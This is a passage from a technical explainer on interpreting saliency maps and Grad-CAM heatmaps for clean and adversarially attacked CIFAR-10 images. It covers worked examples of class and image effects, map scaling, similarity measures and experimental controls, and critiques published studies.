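If one input value feeds all four units with a weight of 1, its map value is the sum of a column, which is −0.1 for the plain gradient, 1.3 for deconvolution and 0.5 for guided back-propagation. Only the −0.1 is a derivative of the cat logit with respect to the input. A small increase in the input strengthens the ear response, which raises the logit, and the snout response, which lowers it slightly more, so the logit falls. Deconvolution also includes the value for a whisker unit that is switched off and has no effect on the logit.

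Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, devised guided back-propagation after they had built networks without max pooling. Without the switches that max pooling provides, the deconvolution method no longer produced sharp, recognisable structure from the higher layers. Guided back-propagation, which combines the two ReLU rules, did. To give deconvolution a fairer test, they added max pooling to the finished network and also tried another network that had used it from the start. Judging by eye, they found that guided back-propagation still gave cleaner pictures. Clean pictures are not necessarily faithful, however, and later work found that guided back-propagation partly reconstructs the input image.

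Without max pooling there are no switches, so nothing in the deconvolution rule depends on the image, and the maps can't show how a network's response to clean and attacked images differs. For example, a three-stage CIFAR ResNet has no max pooling, so a deconvolution map that starts from its cat logit is the same for a clean cat image, its attacked copy and a photograph of a truck. Guided back-propagation avoids this problem because it also depends on which units were active in the forward pass.

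But guided back-propagation also misses some pixels that affect the output. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of the method, explains that a pixel stands out only if it connects to the output by a path on which every ReLU is active and every derivative is positive. A pixel can also raise the "cat" output through two negative weights in a row, by suppressing something that suppresses "cat". Guided back-propagation drops this path, which the plain gradient includes. It also drops the snout unit in the table, so the guided map for "cat", like the positive-gradient heatmaps, may barely show an attack that strengthens the snout response. The guided map for "dog" is more likely to show it.

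### Guided Grad-CAM and an ambiguous name

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a guided back-propagation map by a Grad-CAM heatmap for the same target class. The program first enlarges the heatmap to the size of the image:

$$G_{ijk} = B_{ijk}\cdot \mathrm{Up}\big(L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}}\big)_{ij}$$

$B$ is the guided back-propagation map, with three colour values per pixel, and $\mathrm{Up}$ enlarges the heatmap. $B$ supplies the fine detail, and the heatmap fades whatever lies outside its bright region. If a pixel on a whisker has a value of 0.5 in $B$ and the heatmap is 0.8 there, the product is 0.4.

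Suppose the product falls to 0.2 after an attack. The whisker's value may have halved, or it may have stayed the same while the heatmap shifted away from the whisker. The product can't distinguish these cases, so both factors need to appear beside it. The product also has the heatmap's coarse grid, so on a CIFAR network with a 4 by 4 grid, a change in one cell can dim or brighten fine detail across a large part of the picture.

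The term "saliency map" can refer to more than one method. Aldahdooh and colleagues include a saliency map in their six-panel comparison and label it only as a map generated with back-propagation. In the text, they describe the method as "a variant of the deconvolution approach" and cite the paper by Springenberg and colleagues, whose abstract uses nearly the same words for guided back-propagation. They also call the product of this map and the heatmap guided Grad-CAM. The panel therefore almost certainly shows guided back-propagation, although a reader who saw only the caption could reasonably take it for the plain gradient.

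Others use the term differently. Birchfield uses it for the gradient of the predicted class's score, as Simonyan and colleagues did. Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, allows both the signed gradient and its absolute value. In the four-unit example, these choices would give −0.1, 0.1 or 0.5 for the same input. Anyone comparing clean and attacked maps should therefore state which backward rule they used and how they handled the signs and colour channels.

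### Why plain maps look noisy

On most networks, a plain gradient map looks like scattered dots, with a loose cluster around the object and many more in the background. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) reviews three earlier explanations of this noise, two of which led to new kinds of map.

One explanation blames the ReLUs and max pooling. They make the logit a patchwork of linear pieces, and the gradient jumps wherever two pieces meet. A slightly different photograph of the same cat could then have quite different dots. SmoothGrad deals with this by adding random noise to the image many times and averaging the gradients:

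$$\phi^{\text{SG}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla_x z_c(x + \varepsilon_n), \qquad \varepsilon_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

$N$ is the number of noisy copies and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. Some programs average the absolute values of the gradients instead. If a pixel's gradient is 0.3 in half of the copies and −0.3 in the other half, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 0.3. Sarpong and Commey point out that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed network, whose output is the original network's output averaged over the noise. The absolute average isn't the gradient of any smoothed network.

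Strong noise can undo the attack on an adversarial image, as Score-CAM's masks can, so it is worth checking how many noisy copies keep the wrong label.

Another explanation is saturation. A feature may have raised the logit as far as it can, so that a little more or less of it makes no difference. For example, a network with one input and the output $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though the output is 1 only because of the input. In the saliency map of a real image, important pixels could appear dark for the same reason, and rescaling the map for display then makes weak gradients elsewhere look stronger.

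Gradient times input is the simplest attempt at measuring contributions instead of sensitivities:

$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input accounts for how much of the input is present, which a plain gradient ignores. For a linear model without a bias, the resulting values add up exactly to the score. Kim and colleagues list this method among the attempts to overcome saturation, but it doesn't help in the example, where $2 \times 0$ is still 0. It also gives every black pixel a value of 0, even if brightening that pixel would change the label.

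Integrated gradients do solve the example. The method starts from a baseline image $x'$, often all black, and follows a straight line to the real image, collecting gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the one-input network has a gradient of 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, which is the whole output. The values always add up to $z_c(x) - z_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, according to Sarpong and Commey, and each point needs one backward pass.

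An integrated-gradients map depends on the baseline. Any pixel that equals its baseline value gets exactly 0, so with a black baseline a black cat can vanish from the map. Using a blurred copy of the image or an average of training images as the baseline avoids that failure but changes what the map means, since each value is a contribution relative to the baseline. The straight line from the baseline to the image may also pass through images unlike anything in the training data, such as a very dark photograph, where the network's gradients have little to do with its normal behaviour.

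### A test on CIFAR-10

Kim and colleagues set out to refute the remaining explanation for the noise, that the network does depend on pixels that look random to a person. They replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixels and trained a CNN on the result. The patch held no information about the class, and the test accuracy hardly changed. Yet the saliency maps were not zero inside the patch, even in its inner 8 by 8 pixels, where the first layer's 3 by 3 filters could not overlap the photograph. Kim and colleagues concluded that a saliency map can misrepresent which pixels the network depends on.

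Their own explanation is that the network fails to filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass. If an irrelevant feature has a positive value, it passes through the ReLU, which then lets the gradient through in the backward pass. They tested this on 100 correctly classified images, ten per class, with the object marked by hand or with a mask. They blanked out parts of the intermediate feature maps, either on the object or on the background, and measured the margin between the correct class's logit and its nearest rival. Blanking the object reduced the margin more. But when they looked at the feature maps, the network seemed to keep background features about as readily as object features.

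 That last observation rests on visual inspection, and Kim and colleagues left the counting to future work.

They also traced the gradient back through Inception V4, a larger network trained on ImageNet. Background gradients were relatively small in the higher layers and grew toward the input pixels, because each layer multiplies the noise again. Trimming the finished map can't undo this, so their method, RectGrad, trims the signal at every layer. The signal passes back through a ReLU only if the unit's activation times its gradient exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, the result is guided back-propagation times the input, except that RectGrad removes negative values at the end.

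The patch experiment shows that a pixel can have a gradient without carrying any information about the class, which is a narrower conclusion than that the gradient is "untruthful". The gradient is still a correct derivative, and changing the patch slightly would still change the logit. In the version of the experiment that Kim and colleagues used to compare methods, the patch was the same in all images, so training would have done little to make the network ignore changes in it. They also caution that the noise may not all come from irrelevant features. Sensitivity to irrelevant pixels is itself relevant to studying attacks, since an attacker can exploit it. Adversarially trained networks, which have learned to withstand such attacks, tend to have cleaner gradients.

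### The same gradients drive the attack

As shown earlier, the attacker's loss gradient is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients, with weight $p_y - 1$ for the correct class $y$ and $p_k$ for every other class $k$. The plain saliency map for any class $k$ is computed from that class's signed gradient $\nabla_x z_k$, so FGSM uses the same gradients as the maps.

Suppose the network gives a cat photograph 80% for "cat" and 20% for "dog". The gradient with respect to one pixel's red value is −0.04 for the cat logit and 0.06 for the dog logit. The loss gradient is −0.2 × (−0.04) + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.02. It is positive, so FGSM raises the red value by the full budget of 8/255. To a first approximation, this lowers the cat logit by 0.0013 and raises the dog logit by 0.0019.

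Such tiny effects add up over 3,072 values, as they do in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model. With gradients in place of that model's weights, moving every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises (or lowers) one logit gives a first-order change of

$$|\Delta z_c| \approx \epsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

With an illustrative mean absolute gradient of 0.05, for pixel values between 0 and 1, this would come to 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.05, or about 4.8. For comparison, logits of 4 for "cat" and 2 for "dog" differ by only 2.

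The sum contains the same absolute gradients that a plain saliency map displays, although the map keeps only one colour channel per pixel. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient, so its perturbation is equally strong everywhere. The perturbation's effect on the logit still varies with the size of the gradient, so the map shows roughly where that effect comes from.

This also affects how to interpret the dim background of a map. Suppose the cat covers a third of the image and has a mean absolute gradient of 0.09, while the background has 0.03. The average is still 0.05. The cat accounts for about 2.9 of the 4.8, and the background accounts for the other 1.9, or 40%, even though it would look like faint noise on the map and a viewer might well ignore it.

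A saliency map for one class only partly shows which pixels help an attack. If a pixel has a gradient of 0.05 for both "cat" and "dog", it is bright in both maps, but changing it moves the two logits together and leaves the gap between them the same. A map of $\nabla_x z_{\text{dog}} - \nabla_x z_{\text{cat}}$ is closer to what the attacker uses. FGSM also uses the signs of the loss gradient, which needn't match those of any single logit's gradient, so it usually changes one logit by less than the sum above.

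The 4.8 is a first-order estimate as well, and ReLUs may switch on or off before the perturbation reaches its full size. Integrated gradients can remove this error. With the clean image as the baseline and the attacked image as the endpoint, $\eta = x_{\text{att}} - x_{\text{clean}}$ is the perturbation, and completeness gives

$$z_c(x_{\text{att}}) - z_c(x_{\text{clean}}) = \sum_i \eta_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial z_c(x_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\eta)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

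Each term is the share of the logit's change that the method assigns to one input value. The terms add up to the full change, apart from the error of the numerical sum, but a curved path between the same two images could divide the change differently than the straight path does.

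## How to compare the maps of a clean and an attacked image

A clean image's map and an attacked image's map can differ because the attack changed the network's response, or because the researcher computed the two maps differently. A difference in target class is the easiest to overlook, because many programs compute the map for whichever class the network predicts, and the attack may change that class.

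### Three choices of target class

Suppose the network labels a clean photograph "cat" and its attacked copy "dog". The usual comparison puts the clean image's cat map next to the attacked image's dog map, so each map explains the label the network gave. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) defends using the predicted label because users often have no other label and also want to understand mistakes. In its example, a ResNet-18 mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead, and the heatmap was bright on the tail instead of the whole body. These are good reasons to use the predicted class when explaining a single prediction, but comparing maps this way changes both the image and the class.

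*STROKE* (2026) attacks photographs by painting small coloured strokes on them, and compares the predicted-class heatmaps before and after for a few examples. The bright regions often moved off the object, which is presented as a sign that the strokes influence the model's "attention patterns". But the wrong class's heatmap on the clean photograph may already have been bright in the new place.

Mapping the true class on both images shows whether the evidence for that class weakened or moved. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this on a photograph of a cat and a dog, attacked so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" only 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The Grad-CAM heatmaps for the two animals still highlighted them, which the paper presents as robustness to adversarial noise. But the attack may have raised the airliner logit while hardly changing the cat logit, and a rescaled heatmap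 wouldn't show a weaker cat response.

Computing the heatmap for the wrong class on both images shows whether the evidence for that class was there before the attack. *Heat and Blur* (2020) presents three attacked ImageNet photographs whose heatmaps for the wrong class resemble objects of that class, even though the wrong class is very different from the true one. Heatmaps for the same class on the clean photographs would show whether the attack created the resemblance or strengthened a faint one.

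*Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2021) makes all three comparisons for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, but it shows example overlays and does not measure the differences. In its formula for the attacked image's Grad-CAM map, the left side is labelled as the map for the wrong class, but the right side differentiates the true class's output. This is probably a misprint, but a program that followed the formula would compute the map for the true class.

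### Two attacks with the same logits

The two-channel network from earlier shows how much the choice of class matters. Its ear and snout channels have weights 2 and −1 for "cat", and −1 and 2 for "dog". On the clean photograph, the ear response is 4 in the top left and the snout response is 2 on the carpet in the bottom right.

Consider two attacks that both weaken the ear response to 2 and strengthen the snout response to 4. Attack 1 leaves the snout response on the carpet:

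$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

Attack 2 moves it onto the cat's ears:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Global average pooling ignores position, so the averages are 0.5 and 1 in both cases. The cat logit falls from 1.5 to 0, the dog logit rises from 0 to 1.5, and the network now assigns "dog" a probability of 82%. But the class activation maps are quite different. The table lists their top-left and bottom-right values; the other two cells are always 0.

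| Target class | Clean image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8, −2 | 4, −4 | 0, 0 |
| Dog | −4, 4 | −2, 8 | 6, 0 |

In a predicted-class comparison, attack 1 moves the map's peak from the cat's ears to the carpet, while attack 2 leaves it on the ears. A viewer might conclude that only attack 1 shifted the network's response away from the cat.

The cat map after attack 2 is blank, although both feature maps are active in the top-left cell. The ear response adds 4 to that cell and the snout response subtracts 4. A blank map can therefore mean either that there is no evidence about a class or that the evidence for and against it cancels out.

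### The class effect and the image effect

The change in the predicted-class map can be split in two by adding and subtracting the dog map of the clean image. With $x$ for the clean image and $x'$ for the attacked one,

$$M_{\text{dog}}(x') - M_{\text{cat}}(x) = \underbrace{M_{\text{dog}}(x) - M_{\text{cat}}(x)}_{\text{class effect}} + \underbrace{M_{\text{dog}}(x') - M_{\text{dog}}(x)}_{\text{image effect}}$$

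The class effect involves only the clean image, so the attack contributes nothing to it except the choice of the wrong class. For attack 1, the split is

$$\begin{pmatrix}-10&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-12&0\\0&6\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

Most of the apparent movement comes from computing the two maps for different classes. The dog map already peaked on the carpet before the attack. In the top left, the attack raised the dog map slightly because it weakened the response to the ears, which counts against "dog".

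For attack 2, the split is

$$\begin{pmatrix}-2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-12&0\\0&6\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&-4\end{pmatrix}$$

Here the image effect is large, but the class effect nearly cancels it, so the predicted-class maps look alike even though the attack moved the evidence for "dog" from one corner to the other.

The average of each matrix is a difference between two logits. The class effect averages −1.5 because the dog logit was 1.5 below the cat logit on the clean image. The image effect averages 1.5 because the attack raised the dog logit by 1.5. The split into these two effects works for any kind of map, but the averages equal logit differences only for signed, unscaled CAM values.

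The split also depends on the order of the two steps. If a researcher changes the image first, using the cat map, and then switches to the dog map, the image effect for attack 1 is −4 in the top left and −2 in the bottom right, and the class effect is −6 and 12 in the same cells. The class effect is still larger, but the values in individual cells differ between the two orders, so both orders or their average are worth reporting.

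The class effect can also make a map jump in the middle of an attack. A CNN's feature maps change continuously with the pixels, so the CAM for a fixed class changes gradually as the perturbation grows. But a program that draws the map for the predicted class switches from the cat map to the dog map when the dog logit exceeds the cat logit. If both maps are plotted at every PGD step, readers won't mistake this switch for a sudden change inside the network.

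### The layer

Both maps must come from the same layer, preferably one chosen before looking at the results. *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM* (2022) shows heatmaps for every layer of VGG-16, two ResNets and an Inception network as the perturbation budget grows. With that many heatmaps, it would be easy to find a layer that supports almost any conclusion.

The last convolutional layer of a CIFAR ResNet is useful for this comparison because the CAM weights are the same for every image. Any difference between the clean and attacked maps for a class therefore comes entirely from changes in the feature maps. In attack 1, for example, the dog map rises by 4 on the carpet because the snout response there rises by 2 and its weight is 2.

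In an earlier layer, the attack can also change the weights, because it switches ReLUs on and off in the layers above. If $\alpha_k$ and $A^k$ are the Grad-CAM weight and feature map for the clean image, and primes mark the attacked image, one channel's contribution changes by

$$\alpha'_k A'^k - \alpha_k A^k = \alpha_k\,(A'^k - A^k) + (\alpha'_k - \alpha_k)\,A'^k$$

The first term on the right is the effect of the changed response, and the second is the effect of the changed weight. A change in weight can therefore brighten a region even when the layer's response to it is unchanged.

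### The scale

To rescale a map $e$ to run from 0 to 1, programs commonly use a formula given in *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022):

$$\tilde e = \frac{e - \min(e)}{\max(e) - \min(e)}$$

If a program applies a ReLU first, as Grad-CAM does, the smallest value in the example is 0, so the formula divides each map by its own maximum. Attack 1 lowers the cat map's peak from 8 to 4 and raises the dog map's peak from 4 to 8, but after scaling, all four peaks are 1. The two cat heatmaps look identical, and so do the two dog heatmaps, so the display hides the image effect completely. The predicted-class heatmaps still show a bright cell moving from one corner to the other.

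The formula causes another problem on signed maps, because it rescales zero to a different value in each map. The clean cat map runs from −2 to 8, so a cell with no contribution becomes 0.2. After attack 1 the map runs from −4 to 4, so the same cell becomes 0.5. The two empty corners look brighter, although nothing in them has changed. A colour scale with a fixed colour for zero prevents this.

The blank cat map of attack 2 can't be scaled, because the formula gives 0/0. In a real network the cancellation would rarely be exact, and scaling could turn the tiny remainder into a vivid heatmap.

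A shared scale keeps differences in strength visible. If we divide every heatmap in the example by 8, the cat peak falls from 1 to 0.5 and the dog peak rises from 0.5 to 1. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends using one scale for a set of maps from the same method, based on the 99th percentile instead of the maximum to limit the influence of outliers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes clipping each map at its own 99th percentile, because one extreme pixel can otherwise leave the rest of the map nearly dark.

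Clipping a CIFAR saliency map at the 99th percentile affects about ten of its 1,024 pixels. This is usually harmless, but after a one-pixel attack the altered pixel may be among them, and clipping would make it look no brighter than the other clipped pixels. An 8 by 8 heatmap has only 64 cells, so its 99th percentile is close to its maximum.

Dividing by the maximum is also a poor choice for numerical comparisons. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), which compares maps of trained and randomised networks, points out that the maximum of a normally distributed sample grows with the sample size. Dividing by such an unstable number adds variance to the distance between two maps. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) divides by the sum of the absolute values instead, and *FRInGe* (2026) divides by the map's Euclidean length.

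Both divisions remove overall strength so that the comparison measures only the pattern. Strength therefore needs to be measured separately. For example, the length of the cat map falls from 8.2 to 5.7 under attack 1. Sarpong and Commey include these choices in a proposed reporting checklist, under which researchers state which output they explained and whether they took absolute values, normalised, clipped or smoothed the map.

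### Measures of similarity

Spearman's rank correlation sorts the cells of each map by value and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. If no values are tied, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between cell $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of cells. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. The maps in the example have ties, which get their average rank:

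| Maps compared | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class: cat on clean, dog on attacked | −1 | 0.82 |
| True class: cat on both | 1 | Undefined (blank map) |
| Wrong class: dog on both | 1 | −0.82 |

Changing only the class for which the maps are computed can change their correlation from 1 to −1. Keeping or discarding the signs of the map values also matters, so *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports rank correlations with and without absolute values. For attack 1, taking absolute values changes the predicted-class correlation from −1 to 0.78, because the same two cells have the largest absolute values in both maps.

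Rank correlation uses only the order of the pixel values, not their size. For the two cat maps of attack 1 it is 1, the maximum, although the evidence against "cat" grew from a quarter of the evidence for it to an equal amount. It also counts every pixel equally, so on a saliency map, rank changes among hundreds of faint background pixels can outweigh a stable bright region. Cosine similarity treats each map as a long vector and measures the cosine of the angle between the two. It is 0.86 for the same cat maps because it depends on the proportions between pixel values, though it doesn't change if all the values in a map are multiplied by the same positive number.

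The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. It compares the maps in small windows and averages the results. For windows with means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero and are commonly 0.0001 and 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1. They also raise the score for faint, unrelated noise. Two windows with equal means, standard deviations of 0.01 and no correlation score 0.82, so two maps with large dim backgrounds can get a high SSIM even if they differ on the object. SSIM also falls when a pattern only moves by a few pixels. It is not very informative for CIFAR heatmaps, because a common window size is 11 by 11 pixels and enlarging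 an 8 by 8 grid to fit mostly adds interpolated values.

Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-valued pixels that the two maps have in common:

$$O_k = \frac{|T_k(a)\cap T_k(b)|}{k}$$

where $T_k$ is the set of those pixels. It misses everything outside the top $k$, as well as changes in order and strength within it. A pixel that moved next door counts the same as one that moved across the image. The result also needs comparing with chance, which is $k/n$. With $k = 100$, the value that Ghorbani and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, two unrelated maps share about 10% of their top pixels. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, relay an earlier criticism that such ranking measures can penalise changes in a map unfairly.

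Centre-of-mass shift does take distance into account. For a map $m$ without negative values, the centre is the average position weighted by brightness, and the shift is the distance between the two centres:

$$C(m) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\,(i,j)}{\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}}, \qquad \Delta = \|C(a) - C(b)\|_2$$

Ghorbani and colleagues found that, of their three measures, this one agreed best with how much a map seemed to have changed. But it doesn't detect when a bright spot spreads out evenly or splits into two spots on opposite sides, because the centre stays in the same place. Negative values need to be removed or made positive before the centre is calculated, because the formula divides by the map's sum, which is 0 for the clean dog map in the example.

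Earth mover's distance handles some of these cases. It treats brightness as piles of earth and finds the least work needed to turn one map into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) compared measures for scoring predictions of where people look in a picture, and found that only this one accounts for distance. It ranked models much as several simpler measures did in that comparison, so the extra computation may not always be worthwhile.

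### Controls

A low similarity is hard to interpret without knowing how much a harmless perturbation changes the map. Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel value in ImageNet photographs by 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. For all three saliency methods they tested, the maps before and after shared on average less than 30% of their top 1,000 pixels. An overlap of 30% after an attack limited to the same pixel change would therefore be weak evidence that the attack had redirected the saliency. The same random noise hardly changed the maps' overall shape, so the result of this control also depends on the similarity measure.

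Noise used as a baseline should be as large as the attack's perturbation. *eXIAA* (2025) used Gaussian noise as a baseline for an attack on saliency maps, but the noisy images stayed closer to the originals than the attacked images, so part of any difference between the maps could come from the size of the perturbation. For PGD, a simple solution is to randomly flip the signs of the attack's perturbation, which preserves its size in every norm if no pixel leaves the legal range. For a one-pixel attack, the researcher can apply the same change to a random pixel.

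Drawing several random perturbations is better than drawing one. *FRInGe* keeps the target class fixed, draws ten random perturbations and reports the largest change in the map relative to the size of the perturbation. The largest value suits a test of a map's stability, but a comparison with an attack can use all ten values to see whether the attack's value falls outside the usual range.

The predicted labels of the noisy images also need checking. In an example by Kiourti and colleagues, the network misclassified about half of the copies with uniform noise of up to 0.05 per value, and 85% of those with noise of up to 0.06. They argue that two images should count as similar only if the predicted class's logit is also close, since a map ought to change when the output does. A clean image and its successfully attacked copy usually fail this test because the attack is designed to change the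 output, so a changed map isn't necessarily a fault of the mapping method.

A changed map does not by itself explain the new label. Ghorbani and colleagues built perturbations that drastically altered the maps without changing the label. In one case, the saliency map for a correctly classified truck shifted to the cloud above it.

Failed attacks provide a control that random noise can't, because they come from the same algorithm and budget as the successful ones. If the true-class maps change as much when the label stays the same as when it flips, the change in the maps probably didn't cause the flip. Mixing the two groups would also distort the predicted-class comparison, because the class effect is zero for every image that keeps its label. Before the attack, the correct logit should lead by a similar margin in both groups, since attacks are more likely to fail on images that the network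 classified with a wide margin.

It may not be possible to tell from a heatmap alone which group an image belongs to. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) tried to make an ImageNet classifier label a generated picture of a cat "ambulance" by adding a minivan to the background. In one version the attack failed and "ambulance" ranked only third, but the Grad-CAM heatmap was still concentrated on the minivan. Jiang and colleagues interpret such a map as showing evidence for the target class that was too weak to make it the top prediction.

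Finally, a comparison needs many images, picked at random from those the network classified correctly before the attack. Ghorbani and colleagues averaged their ImageNet results over 512 images. For each image, the researcher can subtract the change under noise from the change under attack, then report how the differences are distributed. A few overlays can't replace this, because even if an attack moved the peak in only 1% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the researcher would still have 100 striking examples to choose from.

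## What the maps show on clean and attacked CIFAR images

Two 2021 papers compare maps of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, but both rely on example images. A 2022 paper measured the change over a whole test set, but used photographs of faces. These comparisons leave little doubt that attacks change the maps, but how they change depends on the attack and the target class. The common summary that an attack moves the heatmap off the object therefore fits only some cases.

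### Handwritten digits and CIFAR photographs

Aldahdooh and colleagues computed their six panels for both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits on a black background. The saliency stays mostly on the digit in MNIST images, but in CIFAR images it spreads beyond the object into the surrounding texture, even when the image is clean.

They conclude that the background can distract the network, and that a small perturbation to such an image will strongly affect its saliency and so lead the network to another class. The first conclusion is plausible, since many weak background gradients can add up to a large change in a logit. The second gets the order of events wrong, because the network doesn't use its saliency map to classify an image. The perturbation changes the activations, and both the map and the label depend on them. One can also change without the other,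 as Ghorbani and colleagues showed with perturbations that changed the maps but not the labels.

The contrast between the two datasets may also have a simpler cause in MNIST's uniform black background, which gives the filters no edges or texture to respond to. Guided back-propagation passes a signal back only through active units, so the map of a digit on black will tend to be dark around the digit, whatever the network has learned. The networks differ too, since the panel showing a layer's output comes from the 10th layer for MNIST and the 27th for CIFAR. In the same paper's tests of attack detectors, the FGSM budgets range from 32 to 80 on the pixel scale for MNIST and from 8 to 32 for CIFAR-10, so the attacked images aren't equally perturbed either.

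Aldahdooh and colleagues also noticed that the Grad-CAM heatmap of a clean image doesn't always cover the regions that are bright in the saliency map. They infer that the network doesn't necessarily use the salient regions to predict the correct class. But the two maps measure different things, so they can disagree even when both are computed correctly.

They attribute the mismatch to over-parametrised classifiers, which have far more weights than such a simple task needs, but they don't test this. Testing it would mean training narrow and wide networks on the same images and checking whether the mismatch grows with width, but the figures use only one classifier for each dataset. The earlier work they cite for the explanation, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that networks with more capacity were more robust, so it doesn't obviously support them.

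In the attacked rows, different attacks on the same image give different heatmaps and guided Grad-CAM maps. Aldahdooh and colleagues think this confirms their explanation, but a small network could behave the same way. The attacks may also have led to different wrong classes, which alone could make the predicted-class heatmaps differ. The description of the figures doesn't include the target class, so it's unclear whether this happened.

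### The pixel attack and PGD on one ResNet

Kotyan and Vargas name the target class in each of their three comparisons. They attacked their CIFAR-10 ResNet with the pixel attack and with PGD, using the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Their saliency maps come from guided back-propagation and their heatmaps from the last convolutional layer. Each figure has three examples of the pixel attack and two of PGD. The table summarises how they describe the attacked image's map compared with the clean image's.

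| Map | Target class | Pixel attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Predicted | Shifts to the changed pixels | Spreads out around the object |
| Saliency map | True | Hardly changes | Spreads out |
| Saliency map | Wrong | Changes clearly | Spreads out |
| Heatmap | Predicted | Moves towards the changed pixels or away from them | Stays in the same region |
| Heatmap | True | Hardly changes | Strongly distorted |
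| Heatmap | Wrong | Changes most | Comes to resemble the clean image's true-class heatmap |

The fixed-class heatmaps show that, under PGD, the evidence for the true class broke up and evidence for the wrong class replaced it on the object. Someone who saw only the predicted-class heatmaps could think that PGD had not changed them. Attack 2 in the earlier worked example has the same pattern, where the class effect hid a large image effect.

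The pixel attack's unchanged true-class heatmap is easy to misread in the opposite way, as a sign that the evidence for the true class survived. Take the two-channel network again, with weights 2 and −1 for "cat" and −1 and 2 for "dog". Suppose one changed pixel sets off a snout response of 6 in the top right and affects nothing else:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&6\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

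The two class activation maps become

$$M_{\text{cat}}=\begin{pmatrix}8&-6\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}\qquad M_{\text{dog}}=\begin{pmatrix}-4&12\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The cat logit falls from 1.5 to 0, the dog logit rises from 0 to 3, and "dog" now has a probability of 95%. But Grad-CAM's ReLU removes the −6, so the cat heatmap doesn't change. The dog heatmap's peak moves from the carpet to the changed pixel. The example reproduces what Kotyan and Vargas saw, even though the attack erased the cat's lead partly by adding evidence against "cat", which a map that kept negative values would have shown.

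A changed pixel can also change the prediction by weakening the network's response to the cat's ears. The dog heatmap would then stay on the carpet, away from the pixel, but the cat heatmap would fade or go blank.

Kotyan and Vargas's formulas differentiate the probability of a class instead of its logit, so their heatmaps also depend on the other classes' logits. If cat and dog are the only likely classes, the gradient for "dog" is the gradient for "cat" with the opposite sign. The two heatmaps are then exact opposites before the ReLU, and no cell can be bright in both after it. Kotyan and Vargas note that one class's heatmap sometimes moves away from the changed pixel while another's concentrates on it, and they suggest that the network has learned complementary features. If their program followed the formulas, much of this pattern would appear regardless of what the network had learned.

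Computing the heatmap from probabilities can also contribute to PGD's distortion of the true-class heatmap. On a clean image with "cat" near 100%, the gradient compares cat with the runners-up, perhaps mostly frog and deer, each weighted by its probability. After a successful attack with "dog" near 100%, it compares cat with dog. The heatmap can therefore change even though its target class is still "cat". Repeating the experiment with logits would remove this effect.

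### The conflicting saliency hypothesis

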